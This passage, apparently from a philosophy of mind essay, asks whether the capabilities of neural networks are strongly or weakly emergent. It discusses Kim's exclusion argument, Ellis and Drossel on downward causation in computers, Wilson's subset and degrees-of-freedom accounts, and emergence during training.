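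Bishop considers a similar objection, that contextual emergence smuggles everything in through background conditions. Bishop replies that people treat some conditions as background because of the question they are asking, not because those conditions matter less. That is true of training data, which can matter as much as the architecture. But an indispensable condition can still be a premise in a successful deduction.

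Bishop and Havlík also disagree about cellular automata. Bishop uses one, the Game of Life, to illustrate a reductive world, in which one rule and a starting pattern settle everything that happens, while Havlík counts patterns in cellular automata as emergent. By Bishop's contrast, training would look as reductive as the Game of Life if the base includes the training data.

A network's capability, such as how reliably it recognizes faces, depends on its context as well as its weights. Suppose a face-recognition network is right about 99% of the faces in one group and 65% in another. It is 99% accurate if everyone who uses it belongs to the first group, but 82% accurate if the groups are equally common. The weights determine its answer for each photograph, but not which photographs people will show it. Anyone with both the weights and the photographs could still calculate the accuracy.

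### No room for an extra power

Strong emergence would require a capability to have powers that the neurons and their rules do not account for. For a finished network, there is a direct argument against this. Once a language model has produced its probabilities for the next token, software usually picks a token at random according to them. If θ stands for the weights, x for the input and u for the random numbers used in the choice, then

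output = F(θ, x, u)

F consists of multiplications, additions and a few other known operations. If the model gives "578" a probability of 0.9, for example, the software might choose that token whenever u, a number between 0 and 1, is below 0.9. Somebody who knew θ, x and u could work out the output by hand. For a model with 70 billion weights, this would take about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or roughly 4,400 years at one operation a second. Broad's archangel could do the calculation despite its length.

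Rounding complicates this only slightly. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding them from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Large computers do not always add numbers in the same order, so the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. Havlík mentions such effects but agrees that the indeterminism is only apparent. Once F includes the order of the additions and the rounding rule, the output is determined again.

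A strong emergentist could propose an extra term G that is zero in small networks and changes the output of large ones, much as a chemical emergentist could add a term to the Hamiltonian. The case against G is even stronger than the case against the chemical term, because engineers specified F, unlike the laws of chemistry, and they test computer chips against arithmetic. If a chip running a large model departed from F, they would treat it as a fault and look for the cause. They would not need G to explain why the model adds correctly, because F already gives the correct answers.

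This argument does not cover properties that have no effect on the output. Some philosophers think that conscious experience is strongly emergent but causes nothing, and arithmetic could not refute that. The argument does cover capabilities, because having a capability consists in producing the right outputs.

Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue that strong emergence happens in every computer. If a user loads a chess program instead of one that calculates airflow over a wing, different electrons flow through different transistors, so by their counterfactual test the program causes what happens at the physical level. They also point out that many machines and programming languages can implement the same algorithm. *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012) infers from this that lower-level physics does not drive the process.

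The electrons in a computer would move differently if another program were loaded, but loading it would also change the physical state of the computer's memory. That change could explain the different motion under the ordinary laws of physics. Ellis and Drossel accept that the physical state at any moment fixes the state of the program at that moment, but they deny that an earlier physical state always fixes later outcomes. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) similarly denies that any physical level of a computer is causally closed by itself.

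Even if they are right about electrons, their argument doesn't show that a model's ability to add has any extra power. In this case, the program they say controls the electrons is the arithmetic of F. If F controls the hardware, it also determines the output, so the ability to add contributes nothing beyond what F computes.

### Kim's exclusion argument

If F settles everything, a capability may seem to do no work at all. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a general argument of this kind, known as the exclusion argument. Suppose that a model reads "347 + 231 =" and outputs "578", and that someone explains this by saying that the model can add. The explanation seems to commit them to five claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in general form:

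- **Dependence:** the ability depends on the network's weights and activity, which are enough to produce it.
- **Reality:** the ability is real.
- **Efficacy:** the ability causes things, such as the output "578".
- **Distinctness:** the ability is not the same thing as this particular arrangement of weights and activity.
- **Closure:** every lower-level effect, including the activity that produces "578", has a complete lower-level cause.

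Closure implies that the weights and the earlier activity are enough to cause the output. Efficacy implies that the ability causes it too, and distinctness implies that these are two causes. The output is then overdetermined, like a window that breaks when two people's stones hit it at the same moment. That can happen occasionally, but it would be strange if every answer from every model had two independent causes. Kim concluded that we should give up distinctness and treat the ability as nothing but the lower-level activity. One could also give up efficacy and say that the ability causes nothing.

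The argument works the same way if the ability's effect is another high-level event. Suppose the model writes out its working, and adding the units correctly helps it add the tens correctly. Adding the tens also depends on lower-level activity, which already has a complete cause in earlier activity.

If the argument succeeds, it applies to neurons as well as capabilities. *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2023) notes that it repeats at each lower level until it reaches basic particles. An artificial neuron depends on transistors, and transistors depend on electrons, so by the same reasoning neurons would have no causal power of their own. The argument therefore can't show that neurons have causal power that capabilities lack. Many philosophers see this as a reason to look for a mistaken premise, while others accept that only the lowest level has causal power of its own.

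### Fewer powers instead of new ones

Strong emergentists answer Kim by denying closure. This answer is unpromising for a network whose output always equals F(θ, x, u). Weak emergentists keep closure and argue that the ability and its base are too closely related to count as rival causes.

The simplest version distinguishes particular events from kinds of event. A particular act of adding 347 and 231 is identical to a particular pattern of activity in the network, so there is only one cause. But adding is multiply realisable, so the kind "adding" is not identical to that kind of activity pattern. Causation holds between the particular events, while the kinds we use to describe them determine which explanation is informative.

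Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker have proposed another answer, in which a higher-level property has only some of the causal powers of its base. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the unit h₁ has a threshold of 0.5, but 0.7 would work equally well for inputs of 0 and 1. With inputs of 0.6 and 0, h₁ fires at the first threshold but not the second. Each set of weights and thresholds therefore has powers that are irrelevant to computing exclusive-or, and that ability consists only of the powers that both versions share.

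On this account, the ability is distinct from its base because it has fewer powers. It does not compete with the base, because the base has all of those powers too. When the network responds correctly to two switches, a single power produces the response, and that power belongs to both the ability and the base.

The ability can also be the better explanation because it has fewer powers. In the encyclopedia's example, a thirsty person reaches for a glass, and would still have been thirsty and reached for it if their brain had been in a slightly different state. Similarly, many small changes to a language model's weights would leave its answer to 347 + 231 unchanged. Saying that the model can add identifies what made the difference to its answer, while a list of its billions of weights would include many details that made no difference.

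Wilson has also developed a version in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent quantities that specify a system's state. An emergent property has fewer of them than its base. In the network that adds modulo 113, a full description of the middle layer gives the activity of 512 neurons, but to a good approximation the answer depends on only five angles, one for each frequency. This reduction holds whether or not anyone has discovered it. Havlík also treats degrees of freedom as an objective way to tell levels apart, but associates new levels with more degrees of freedom rather than fewer.

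Reductionists can object that this adds nothing to the world. If the weights fix everything, they can say that only the weights exist, and that "the ability to add" is a convenient name for a pattern in what the weights do. Weak emergentists reply that patterns are as real as anything else if they are stable and support successful explanations. The two sides then disagree about what to count as real, and no experiment on a network is likely to settle that.

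The subset account may also count too many abilities as emergent. Networks with different weights can memorise the same telephone number, so the ability to recite it is multiply realised and has fewer powers than any one set of weights. It would therefore be as emergent as the ability to add. Requiring fewer degrees of freedom may be more useful, because researchers can measure how well a short description of a network reproduces its behaviour. But the ability to recite the number might meet that condition too, since one variable could be enough to represent whether the network has recognised the prompt.

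### Emergence during training

Kim's argument concerns a capability and a base that exist at the same time. Humphreys instead looks for ontological emergence in change over time. In one form, which he calls fusion, the original things or some of their properties cease to exist when they combine, so nothing is left at the lower level to compete with the whole as a cause.

If only change of this kind can be ontological emergence, people should look for it in training rather than in the finished network. But ordinary training probably does not meet Humphreys's conditions, since it can use the same update rule throughout and does not turn neurons into a different kind of thing.

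A defender of downward causation might find a better example in the update rule. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* lists altering lower-level elements as one way a higher level can act on a lower one. Training seems to do this, since individual weights change because of how well the whole network performs.

We can reasonably describe training as downward causation, in which the performance of the whole network changes its weights, and this explains why the weights end up suited to the task. But the computer calculates each change from the existing weights, the training examples and the activity of the neurons. The network's performance affects the weights only through that calculation, so this kind of downward causation is compatible with weak emergence.

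Havlík rejects the choice between emergence at a moment and emergence over time. In the book's account of cellular automata, a pattern has to appear and then persist, and its persistence is part of what makes it autonomous. This fits capabilities fairly well. A model may learn partway through training to continue a repeated sequence and still do it at the end, after thousands of updates have changed its weights. Wilson's account can also explain this persistence, because the earlier and later weights share the powers that make up the ability.
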